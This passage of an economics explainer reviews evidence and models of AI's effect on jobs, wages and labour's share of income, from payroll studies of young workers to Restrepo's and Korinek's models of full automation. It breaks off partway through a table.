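Interest rates make almost no difference. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies or banks.

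Overhiring does not explain the pattern well either. The decline barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations. They also find that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then returned to roughly its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. If firms were only correcting their overhiring, the decline should have stopped around then, but it continued for more than three years, to about 17 points below the earlier level.

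Education is harder to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the estimate. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as pandemic disruption to their schooling. But the occupations most exposed to AI mostly employ graduates, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so there are few occupations with similar education but different exposure to compare. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect, if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range, which seems reasonable.

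Accounting for remote work makes little difference in the payroll data, but it considerably weakened the link between AI and employment when the economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

A more serious concern is that ADP's customers may not be representative of employers nationwide. They are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers widened by 13 points in the payroll data but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, where the margin of error included zero. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen attribute most of this discrepancy to education, health care and public administration,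 and part of it to revised census weights. The national effect could still be much smaller than 19 per cent.

### Other searches for lost jobs

A national survey gives some support to the payroll findings. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory matched data on the use of Claude to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate. Both are researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They counted a task as exposed only if a language model could speed it up and people were already using Claude for it at work. They gave automated use full weight and assistance half weight. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with 75 per cent of their work covered.

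Unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI moved much as it did among the 30 per cent with no exposure. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so the result rules out a recession confined to office workers but not a gradual loss of jobs. However, young people started jobs in exposed occupations at a 14 per cent lower rate than in 2022, though the fall was only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

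Massenkoff and McCrory caution that the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. Their comparison removes the effect of anything that hits both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, but not of a shock that falls mainly on office workers, as higher interest rates or a correction in technology hiring might have done.

Job postings do not appear to have fallen because of AI. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, examined online postings by about a million American firms between September 2023 and November 2025. They first tested whether industries where more businesses reported using AI went on to post fewer jobs. They then counted a firm as an adopter if it had previously advertised for people with AI skills, and compared its postings from month to month after adjusting for national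 changes. They repeated both tests with delays of one to twelve months and found effects that were close to zero and, if anything, positive. They advise against reading the results as cause and effect, but if the firm-level results were causal, they would mean that AI raised postings by about 0.1 per cent or less in 2025.

Comparing a firm with itself is a good way to exclude interest rates and other national conditions, but success may still lead firms both to adopt AI and to hire more people. Liu and Webber also counted a firm as adopting AI only if it advertised for AI skills, which leaves out a company that buys chatbot subscriptions for its whole staff but doesn't advertise for those skills. They counted all postings together, so a firm that replaced ten openings for junior analysts with ten for electricians would show no change.

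That last point may explain why Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) reached a different result in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used résumés to track 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, separated junior from senior positions, and found that fewer people were entering junior jobs. Their findings and those of Liu and Webber can both be true if firms are changing whom they hire more than how many people they hire.

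Surveys of executives avoid some of these problems by asking about AI directly. Half of the executives who responded to a survey by Baslandze and colleagues said that AI would not replace any roles at their company, and 44 per cent described at least some replacement. Weighted to represent the whole economy, their answers implied that AI would reduce employment by about 500,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4 per cent, mostly in finance and high-skill services. Large firms expected to cut jobs and small firms to add a few. These answers were forecasts, and a survey cannot establish AI's effect on hiring if executives cannot tell how much it contributed to their decisions.

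By November 2026 Barr had reached much the same view. According to Reuters (2026), he said in a speech at Yale that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, and some evidence that AI was adding jobs. He also said that AI already seemed to be replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones. He had cited several of these studies in July, so his judgement is not independent evidence.

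### Pay in exposed jobs

AI has had even less visible effect on pay than on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for both young and older workers. People who stayed with the same employer got slightly smaller real pay rises in exposed jobs, but this was equally true of older and younger workers. Among young people starting new jobs, pay was not obviously related to exposure. The data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the income in highly paid exposed occupations. Executives reported that AI had barely changed their labour cost per worker.

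AI could be harming workers even where pay is steady, because employers rarely cut wages and often hire fewer people first. Opposite effects on pay may also be cancelling out. When AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise and can pay better, even if fewer people do it. Pay tends to fall when AI takes over the difficult parts, because more people can do what remains.

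### How much AI could explain

These estimates allow a rough upper limit on AI's contribution to the recent fall in labour's share. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the share fell by about 3 per cent of its own level. If AI raised output per worker by 0.6 per cent, the executives' figure for 2025, and workers received none of the gain, AI would account for about a fifth of the fall, or 0.3 percentage points. Using the executives' higher expectations for 2026 would raise AI's contribution to between half and three quarters of the fall, but would mean attributing nearly all productivity growth to AI.

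The payroll data also imply a modest upper limit on AI's contribution. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. If AI caused the whole divergence and the young people not hired earned nothing elsewhere, about 1.2 per cent of jobs would have disappeared over three and a half years. Even if output did not fall, that would lower labour's share by at most about 0.6 percentage points, and by less than that because young workers earn less than average. Some of those not hired must also have found other work, perhaps in the less exposed occupations whose growth widened the measured gap. This figure cannot be added to the productivity estimate because the two overlap: a firm that produces as much as before with fewer recruits has become more productive.

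Of these effects, the strongest evidence is that AI caused some of the fall in hiring of young people into jobs it can automate. Interest rates, remote work and weaker schooling do not readily explain why the fall is concentrated among the youngest workers and in the occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Nobody has shown how much of the fall AI caused, and the record-low labour share cannot settle the question because it could also result from firms raising prices faster than pay.

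Most of these studies compare workers, firms or industries that are more affected by AI with others that are less affected, so if fear of replacement made employees everywhere accept smaller pay rises, the comparison would not show it. The job postings data also end in November 2025 and the payroll records in June 2026, so AI could have begun to hold down pay across the economy in the second half of 2026 without the effect appearing in any of these studies.

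## Can pay rise while labour's share falls?

Pay can rise while labour's share of income falls, provided output grows by proportionally more than the share shrinks. This is relative decoupling, and it is the normal result of automation in most economic models. Pay falls outright only under narrower conditions, for instance when AI is a very close substitute for people and the supply of other capital does not keep up. Even when average pay rises, many workers can be left worse off.

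### Displacement, savings and new tasks

Economists usually study automation with the task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. Making a car requires tasks such as designing it, buying parts and welding them, and firms assign each task to the person or machine that does it most cheaply. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) sets out a version in which automation means that a machine becomes able to do a task that only people could do before. A welding robot can completely replace a welder at welding, but not at other tasks.

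Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. The displacement effect lowers them, because workers who lose their tasks compete for those that remain. The productivity effect raises them, because firms automate only when it cuts their costs, and lower costs let the economy produce and buy more, including more of what people still make.

Suppose an economy divides its spending equally among 100 tasks, of which people do 55 and machines 45. Machines then take over five of the people's tasks. Firms can buy any number of machines at a constant price, and all displaced workers find other work.

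| | Output | Total pay | Cost of machines | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| Machines do the five tasks 5% more cheaply | 110.6 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 50% |
| Machines do the five tasks 30% more cheaply | 114.0 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 50% |

Labour's share falls to 50 per cent in both cases, because people now do 50 of the 100 tasks. Pay rises by 3.6 per cent if the machines are much cheaper than people, but by only 0.5 per cent if they are barely cheaper. In the second case output still grows by more than a tenth, but nearly all of the increase pays for the machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so". A self-service checkout may be an example, since it replaces a cashier but leaves the customer to do much of the work.

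Restrepo's equations imply that the average wage rises by roughly the fraction of people's work that machines take over, multiplied by the cost saving. For example, automating a tenth of all work at a saving of 30 per cent raises average pay by about 3 per cent. This result assumes competition and an unlimited supply of capital.

The pay of a particular group can still fall. In Restrepo's model, this happens only if the displaced workers cannot easily move to other tasks and the savings are small. If workers can move freely, everyone's pay moves together, so it all rises with the average. If the savings are large enough, the extra demand outweighs the displacement even for the workers who lost their tasks.

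New tasks counteract automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) show in *Automation and New Tasks* that new tasks in which people have an advantage always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour. If people in the example took on enough new work to be doing 55 of every 100 tasks again, they would receive 55 per cent of a larger output. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks almost kept up with automation in the United States until 1987 but replaced only half of the lost demand afterwards. Nothing in the model guarantees that new tasks will arrive in time, so some economists want governments to steer AI towards creating them.

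Some technical progress displaces no workers. If a firm already uses AI to translate its manuals, a cheaper model lowers the cost of the manuals without taking over another task. In the task model, improvements to machines already in use can raise everyone's pay, even if workers cannot change jobs. AI's effect on wages will therefore depend partly on how much of its progress lets it take over tasks that people now do, and how much improves it at tasks it already does.

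### The experience with robots

Industrial robots are the best-studied case of automation, and labour's share generally fell in the industries that adopted them. Restrepo reports that when an American industry went from no robots to ten per thousand workers, its value added rose by 12.5 per cent, its employment fell by about 6 per cent, and labour's share of its income fell by five percentage points.

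European data show average pay rising while labour's share falls. Restrepo describes a study by Graetz and Michaels that compared industries between 1993 and 2007. Going from the lowest to the highest use of robots raised value added per worker to between 1.9 and 2.7 times its previous level but raised average wages by only about 10 per cent, which is a large relative decoupling. However, employment may have fallen substantially in these industries, and if the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first, average wages would have risen even if nobody got a pay rise.

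Studies of local labour markets are less encouraging. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduces American wages by 0.42 per cent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. They compared local labour markets, then used a model of trade between areas to estimate these national effects. The local effects were nearly twice as large, because a robot in Michigan displaces workers there but makes cars cheaper for buyers across the country. The national estimates still show a loss after including that benefit.

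Comparisons between firms can make automation look better for workers than it is. Firms that automate often hire more people than their competitors, because lower costs bring them more customers. If those customers come from rivals that then shrink, total employment may not rise.

Restrepo cites a more favourable model-based estimate that automation of all kinds, not just robots, has raised American wages by 6 per cent since 1980. That is less than 0.2 per cent a year. If the estimate is right, automation has caused relative decoupling, but workers on average have gained little from it.

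### How close a substitute AI would have to be

Robots take over particular tasks, whereas AI may be able to help with or replace many kinds of work at once. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, represents this with a production function of the form

Y = K^a × M^(1−a)

where Y is output and K is other capital, such as buildings and vehicles. M combines the work of people and AI, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is s. A high s means that AI can easily do what people do. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to the owners of other capital.

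Let a be one third, and suppose firms use so much more AI that M doubles, while the number of workers and the amount of other capital stay the same. Output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59 per cent. The wage is the product of two quantities, and AI moves them in opposite directions:

- An extra hour of human work adds more to M, because people have become scarce relative to AI. The increase is a factor of 2^(1/s), which is 41 per cent if s is 2 and 15 per cent if s is 5.
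- An extra unit of M adds less to output, because the same buildings and vehicles now have to serve twice as much of it. The decrease is a factor of 2^(−1/3), or 21 per cent, whatever s is.

If s is 2, the first effect is larger and the wage rises by 12 per cent. If s is 5, the second effect is larger and the wage falls by 9 per cent. In general, the wage changes by a factor of 2^(1/s − a). With other capital fixed, more AI therefore lowers pay only if s is greater than 1/a, which is 3 here. Labour's share changes by a factor of 2^(1/s − 1), so it falls whenever s is greater than 1.

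| | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before M doubles | 100 | 100 | 55% |
| s = 2, other capital fixed | 159 | 112 | 39% |
| s = 5, other capital fixed | 159 | 91 | 32% |
| s = 2, other capital grows with output | 200 | 141 | 39% |
| s = 5, other capital grows with output | 200 | 115 | 32% |

AI raises pay and lowers labour's share across a wide range of s, from 1 to 3. When s is below 1, AI raises both. The upper limit depends on a, the share of income that goes to other capital. If a were 0.45 instead of one third, pay would start to fall once s passed 2.2.

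Doubling M takes much more than doubling AI, because AI starts as the smaller part of it. With the starting shares in the table, AI's work would have to grow about elevenfold if s is 2 and eightfold if s is 5. The example also starts with AI earning about 12 per cent of all income, so it describes an economy that relies heavily on AI.

Yango sets s at 2 and finds that 10 per cent more AI raises output by 1.4 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent, while labour's share falls by 1 per cent of its initial value. He considers 2 a cautious choice because most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1, and even the high ones are well below 2.

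Those estimates are a poor guide to AI, though, because they come from decades when capital consisted mostly of buildings and machines that could do only a few of the things people do. Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce, and the elasticity may rise as AI improves.

Studies of AI at work suggest that s varies between jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* describes a study in which an AI assistant made workers 15 per cent more productive on average, with the largest gains for the less experienced, and treats this as a sign that AI may complement such workers. But the payroll data on young Americans showed employment falling in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. Neither finding measures s for the whole economy, so Yango's threshold is more useful for understanding what could lower wages than for forecasting whether they will fall.

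### Why the supply of capital matters

In the example with s at 5, wages fall because there are too few buildings, vehicles and other equipment for all the work that people and AI can now do. The same shortage raises the return on such capital by 59 per cent, which gives investors a strong reason to build more. If other capital grows until it regains its old ratio to output, both will have doubled, and an extra unit of M will add as much to output as it did at the start. The 21 per cent loss then disappears and the 15 per cent gain remains, while labour's share stays at 32 per cent.

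Other capital would have to grow by about a third before the wage returned to its original level. At 5 per cent a year, that would take nearly six years, and it would take 14 years for other capital to double. A worker close to retirement might retire before the wage recovered.

The earlier example of 100 tasks also depends on firms being able to get more machines. If they could not, their existing machines would have to cover 50 tasks instead of 45. With a saving of 30 per cent, output would rise by only 1.3 per cent, and pay would fall by 8 per cent.

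Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove a much more general version of this result. They assume competition, a constant interest rate and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. A constant interest rate means that investors will supply as much capital as firms want at the going return. In the simplest case, with one good and one type of worker, everything that does not go to capital goes to workers:

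total pay = output − cost of capital

Suppose output is 100 and firms use capital worth 450. Interest and depreciation come to 10 per cent of that, or 45, which leaves 55 for workers. A new technology then raises output to 110 with the same inputs. Because the interest rate has not changed, the owners of capital still receive 45, and pay rises to 65.

Firms will now want more machines, but they buy only those that add at least as much to output as they cost. If they buy another 280 worth of capital, which costs 28 a year and adds 30 to output, pay rises again, to 67. Output is now 140, so labour's share has fallen from 55 to 48 per cent even though pay has risen at each step.

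In a model with many goods and many types of worker, Caselli and Manning find that new technology raises the average real wage if the price of investment goods does not rise relative to consumer goods. This relative price has fallen for decades, mainly because of computers. If it rises, the owners of existing capital can gain at workers' expense. A lasting shortage of chips would therefore remove the guarantee of a higher average wage, though wages would not necessarily fall. At least one type of worker must gain whether or not the relative price rises.

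A rise in the interest rate could also reverse the result. In the example, an increase of one percentage point would raise the cost of capital by 4.5, so a technology that added less than that to output would leave workers with less than before. Slides in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact* point out that workers would then suffer from too little investment in machines, not too much. This matters for AI because data centres already compete with other borrowers for funds. But a temporary rise in borrowing costs would matter less than a permanent one, since Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting.

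Workers could also lose if something other than labour is scarce. Caselli and Manning give the example of robots that need a rare earth, in which case the gains might go to whoever owns the deposits. Land or electricity could be similarly scarce for data centres. If robots could do everything people do, labour would no longer be scarce, and Caselli and Manning's method is not well suited to that case.

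### A labour share that maximises wages

Autor, who helped develop the superstar explanation for labour's falling share, has since argued that the fall was partly good for pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) starts from the pay identity for an hour of work, in which the average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour.

Autor and Kausik ask which labour share would give the highest wage if capital and labour stayed fixed. They prove that, under constant returns, the answer depends only on capital per hour of work. An economy with a lot of equipment and few workers, for example, may gain from letting machines do more. If its labour share is above the level that gives the highest wage, automation that lowers the share will raise pay.

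The proof does not show that any real economy is in this position. The wage could be highest when labour receives all the income, in which case any automation would reduce it. Autor and Kausik assume that the wage peaks at a labour share between zero and 100 per cent, and they use data to find out which side of that peak countries are on.

Autor and Kausik estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve rich countries they examine. In the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the share, say from 60 to 59.4 per cent of income, would raise the average wage by 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other eleven countries, labour's share rose slightly from the mid-1990s, which they calculate held wage growth back by about 6 per cent.

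These numbers are much less secure than the theorem, because they depend on the unit in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. In the simplest version of their production function, output per hour is proportional to k^(1−λ), where k is capital per hour of work and λ is labour's share. If k is $180, roughly what their American estimate implies, and labour's share falls from 62 to 61 per cent, output per hour rises by a factor of 180^0.01, or 5.3 per cent. The wage rises because this gain is much larger than the 1.6 per cent fall in labour's share.

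If we measure the same capital in hundreds of dollars, k is 1.8. Output per hour then rises by a factor of only 1.8^0.01, or 0.6 per cent, and the wage falls by about 1 per cent, although only the unit has changed. The equation that Autor and Kausik use for their estimates is more complicated, but it also depends on the logarithm of capital per hour, as does their figure for past wage growth. The estimate of 16 per cent therefore deserves little weight. The cost saving in Restrepo's model is a better basis for such a calculation, because a saving of 30 per cent is the same in any unit.

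The assumption of competition also matters. If an employer always pays workers 80 per cent of what they add to revenue, a technology that raises that amount will still raise their pay. But pay can fall if employers or sellers gain power. If firms raise prices until labour's share falls from 55 to 50 per cent, and output does not change, real pay falls by 9 per cent, with no productivity gain to offset the loss. Autor and Kausik accept this, and say their result applies only when innovation or capital accumulation causes the share to fall.

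That condition probably did not hold throughout the period Autor and Kausik studied. Some research attributes much of the decline in labour's share in America to rising profits or weaker worker power, though economists dispute how much. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, about a third of the fall in the share came from prices rising faster than hourly pay. Applying their multiplier to a decline of that kind would wrongly suggest that workers had gained from it.

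Constant returns are more plausible for most industries than for a whole economy that is short of land or electricity. A firm can usually double its output by building a second factory and hiring a second workforce, but doubling the workers and machines in such an economy would less than double its output. Capital per hour would then no longer be enough to determine the best labour share.

### What the average hides

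Average pay can rise while some workers lose a lot. If everyone in a workforce starts on the same pay, and then a tenth take a 15 per cent cut while the rest get a 5 per cent rise, average pay goes up by 3 per cent. Caselli and Manning note that a majority could lose, or that some types of worker could find no demand for their labour even at a wage of zero.

Automation seems to have had very unequal effects in the United States. According to Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021), Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 came from a decline in the relative pay of workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. These workers then had to compete with other less-skilled workers for the remaining jobs, which pushed pay down further. The estimated 6 per cent gain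 in the general level of wages was small by comparison.

Average wages can also rise when low-paid people lose their jobs. If nine employees earn 100 each and a tenth earns 40, their average wage is 94. If the tenth is dismissed, the average rises to 100, although nobody earns more and total pay falls from 940 to 900. Average pay across all adults, counting those out of work as earning nothing, would fall.

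Caselli and Manning find that every type of worker gains if people can move freely between occupations, because better-paid occupations attract recruits until the old pay differences return. They think free movement is a reasonable assumption for the long run, when people choose an occupation at the start of their careers. Over the next few years, it is a poor assumption for a 50-year-old who has spent a career processing insurance claims, because retraining as an electrician would take years and leave few in which to earn back the cost.

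## What would people earn if AI could do every kind of work?

If AI could do every kind of work, people could still earn wages, but no employer would pay them more than the cost of having a machine do the job. As compute grew, labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. Whether total pay would be above or below today's level is much less certain. That depends on how quickly machines take over work, how much other capital people have to work with, and whether they must compete with AI for land and energy.

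### Which work machines would take over

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* assumes that the economy has AGI, meaning that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. A particular job may require an enormous amount of compute, which for physical jobs includes the energy that machines use. Where customers value a human touch, Restrepo assumes that enough extra compute could make up for its absence.

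He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more costly, if the economy is to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and keeping order. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, design, customer support and possibly academic economics, doesn't have to expand for the economy to keep growing.

Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If they did everything except repair power lines, factories and data centres would multiply as compute kept doubling, but the number of repair workers would not. An extra hour of repairs would become so valuable that it would be worth diverting compute to the job, however much compute that took. People might go on repairing lines alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on human labour.

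Some supplementary work might stay entirely human, because the compute needed to do it could produce more elsewhere. Restrepo raises this only as a possibility, although Fortune (2026) reported him as arguing that machines will never take over most human work. Even if some work did stay human, its pay could not keep rising. If replacing a waiter for an hour takes compute that could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods, a restaurant would switch to the machine once it had to pay a waiter more than $30 an hour.

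### From a product to a sum

A made-up economy that produces only meals shows what happens to pay. Each meal takes an hour of cooking and an hour of delivery. People can supply 100 hours of work in total. A machine needs one unit of compute to replace an hour of cooking and four units to replace an hour of delivery.

| | Compute | Meals | Total pay, in meals | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
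| No machines | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Machines can only cook | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Machines can do both jobs | 4,000 | 880 | 80 | 9% |
| Machines can do both jobs | 40,000 | 8,080 | 80 | 1% |

When machines can only cook, people must make every delivery, which limits output to 100 meals. Most of the compute is unused, so compute earns nothing and workers receive all the output. Once machines can also deliver, they can produce a meal with five units of compute and no human help. An hour of human delivery then saves four units of compute, enough to produce four fifths of a meal, so an hour of work earns four fifths of a meal.

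Output now follows a simple rule:

output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is machine compute, H is human work, measured by the compute that would replace it, and A is what one unit of compute adds to output. In the example, A is one fifth and H is 400. Restrepo proves that output approaches this form in any economy with constant returns to scale where all work is a bottleneck. Supplementary work that only people do adds a separate term, but that work is always worth less than the compute that would replace it.

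In the textbook production function, output is a product of capital and labour, so more capital makes each worker more valuable. If AI can do every kind of work, output is instead the sum of what compute and people produce, so more compute doesn't make workers more valuable. Increasing compute from 4,000 to 40,000 units raises output ninefold but leaves total pay at 80 meals.

Philip Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* argues that pay would not necessarily fall to almost nothing if a robot could do the same job with a few cents' worth of electricity. If a little electricity can replace a worker, it can also produce a lot of valuable goods, so its owner will charge a lot for it. In the meal economy, halving the compute required for both jobs leaves pay at four fifths of a meal, because it also halves the compute required for a meal. Pay falls only if machines improve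 mainly at the work people do. If delivery took one unit of compute instead of four, an hour's work would earn half a meal, the same as without machines.

### Why comparative advantage does not protect pay

Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if one country is better than another at producing everything, both gain when each specializes in what it does relatively well and trades for the rest. By the same reasoning, people should always have something to sell to an economy of machines.

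The meal economy satisfies this principle. People are relatively good at delivery and do nothing else. But there are too few people to deliver every meal, so machines deliver most meals, and the cost of machine delivery sets the price. Restrepo points out that this also happens in ordinary trade between a very large country and a small one. The large country produces both goods and determines their relative price, which the small one has to accept.

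Comparative advantage therefore helps predict which jobs people would do but sets no minimum for what they would earn. Barnett (2025) notes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that the principle is consistent with wages too low to buy food. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep, mainly for recreation, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

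### How small labour's share could become

Because people can earn at most what the compute that replaces them would earn, labour's share has an upper limit:

labour share ≤ H / (H + Q)

If machines supply ten times as much compute as human work represents, the limit is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At 100 times, it is about 1 per cent.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers combined perform about 10^21. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain provides, replacing eight billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times the compute of all those computers. Computing capacity would have to double 20 to 26 times to reach ten times that of all human brains. At one doubling every ten months, the recent pace for Nvidia chips, that would take about 16 to 22 years. This estimate is very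 rough because nobody knows how much compute AGI would need to replace a person.

Compute may also grow more slowly. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report that processor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If compute stopped growing, the upper limit on labour's share would stop falling.

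Labour could also keep a substantial share if machines could never do some essential job. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers physical work, which often takes far more compute than reasoning. In an economy that always spends half its income on physical work, people would keep half of all income if machines could never do that work. If machines could do it with a huge but finite amount of compute, labour's share would still fall to zero, but later. In Bara's numerical example, compute grows by about 22 per cent a year, and machines can do all the physical work after 92 years. If compute doubled every ten months, the same increase would take 22 years.

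Checking what AI produces might be another job that machines cannot take over. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that expanding AI work without matching human oversight can produce output that looks useful but damages the economy. This is a good reason to doubt that output would rise in step with compute. But it is an objection to Restrepo's first premise, since an AI that could do all work could also do the checking.

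### A zone without AI

Restrepo argues that AGI could not make workers as a whole poorer than they would be without it. If a representative tenth of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and made meals in the old way, their ten hours of work would produce five meals. In the AI economy, the same ten hours add eight meals to output. If their pay in the AI economy fell below five meals, they would gain by moving to such a zone, or an employer could profit by setting one up and hiring them. In a competitive economy, total pay therefore cannot fall below what people would earn without AI.

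This guarantee applies only to workers' total pay. Suppose half the workers can only cook, the other half can only deliver, and all of them earned half a meal an hour before AGI. Afterwards, cooks earn a fifth of a meal an hour and delivery workers earn four fifths. Total pay is still 50 meals an hour, but each cook earns 60 per cent less.

Restrepo also makes the comparison with an economy that has no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues object that the comparison should be with today's economy, in which machines already do part of the work. In the table, total pay doubles from 50 to 100 meals when machines learn to cook, then falls to 80 when they learn to deliver. AGI leaves these workers better off than they would be without machines but worse off than they were just before it arrived. Restrepo's argument does not rule this out, so it gives little reassurance to people whose pay already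 benefits from partial automation.

### Land, energy and tools

Restrepo's argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone without AI would need land and energy, and AI companies would want them too. Suppose the zone produces 50 meals and pays five of them in rent, which leaves 45 for workers. If demand from data centres and solar farms raises rents to five times their old level, workers keep 25 meals, and if rents rise to ten times their old level, workers keep none.

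Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of things like land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would be at least as high as before, because landowners could keep working their land in the old way. This is correct, but it protects landowners rather than workers, since a tenant whose rent has risen tenfold gains nothing from the landlord's higher income.

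In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek explains that for most of history land was scarce and labour was not. Populations grew until a typical worker produced barely enough to live on. Barnett expects AGI to bring back these conditions eventually, since it would act like an enormous increase in the labour force. Hunger used to set a minimum for wages, because if they fell too low the population shrank and labour became scarcer. With AI, the minimum would be the cost of running a machine, which could be less than a person needs to buy food.

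The strength of this effect depends on how much of the economy's income goes to land. Barnett uses a production function in which each input receives a fixed share of income. If land's share is 5 per cent, a tenfold increase in both capital and labour (including AI) lowers wages by only 11 per cent. A thousandfold increase lowers them by 29 per cent, which productivity growth of 41 per cent would offset. Trammell considers the effect weak at present because natural resources receive a small share of income. It would be stronger if growth raised that share, as it might if nothing could replace farmland.

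Barnett accepts that new technology could keep wages rising for many years, even after companies have deployed AGI widely. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology has physical limits. Productivity could not grow by even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, since that would multiply output by about 10^129. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Over the next 20 years, land is less of a concern than the possibility that other capital, such as railways and factories, could grow much more slowly than the number of AI workers. Barnett stresses that he is forecasting wages, not living standards.

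A zone without AI would also need tools, and these could become expensive even if land did not. Trammell describes an economy in which investors can fund either equipment for workers or machines that produce everything without workers. If the machines become more profitable, investors move capital to them and wages can fall towards zero. For example, if capital receives a third of the zone's income and the return that investors demand quadruples, the zone uses less equipment and its wages halve.

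Investment would normally bring such a high return down, because extra machines are less useful when there are too few people to operate them. Machines that can do everything don't need human operators, so the return could stay high. But this danger depends on machines improving faster than the tools people use. Trammell shows that wages rise if both improve at the same rate.

### Too few chips or too few ideas

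Full automation could stall because firms know how to automate a job but lack the compute, or because they have plenty of compute but don't know how to make it do the job. Restrepo compares these cases, assuming that all work is a bottleneck and that more compute in one part of the economy makes labour elsewhere more valuable.

If compute is the limit, the change is gradual. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Suppose translators can work on manuals, contracts or poetry, and machines need the least compute for manuals and the most for poetry. When machines start on manuals, translators' pay falls for a while as they move to contracts. It recovers once they have all moved, and falls again when machines start on contracts. Total pay across the economy rises throughout, so the losers are mainly people whose tasks firms are automating at the time.

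Pay changes more abruptly if algorithms, rather than compute, limit automation. Firms automate a task as soon as somebody discovers how, because the compute is already available. Pay can jump up or down, and total pay can fall too. The largest losses may fall on the people who had gained the most until then. For example, surgeons might earn $800,000 a year if they were the last people doing work that everyone needed. If compute costing $90,000 a year could then replace a surgeon, surgeons' pay would immediately fall to that level, and they would have no other task to move to.

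Thompson and colleagues expect the effect on pay to vary by occupation, because some tasks require far more compute than others and algorithms improve at different speeds. A shortage of chips could protect one occupation for years while a new algorithm suddenly lowers pay in another.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) studied the path to AGI before Restrepo did, using a model that also includes ordinary capital. The model divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of figures takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot. In the model, AI can do every task below a certain complexity level, which rises exponentially. All the tasks are necessary and hard to substitute for one another.

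The table shows what their equations imply when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. One machine does as much as one worker at any task AI can do, and a worker without machines earns 1.

| Tasks AI can do | Output per worker, 10 machines each | Wage, 10 machines each | Labour share, 10 machines each | Wage, 40 machines each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 3.8 |
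| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | 8.6 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% | 12.8 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% | 10.9 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 1.0 |

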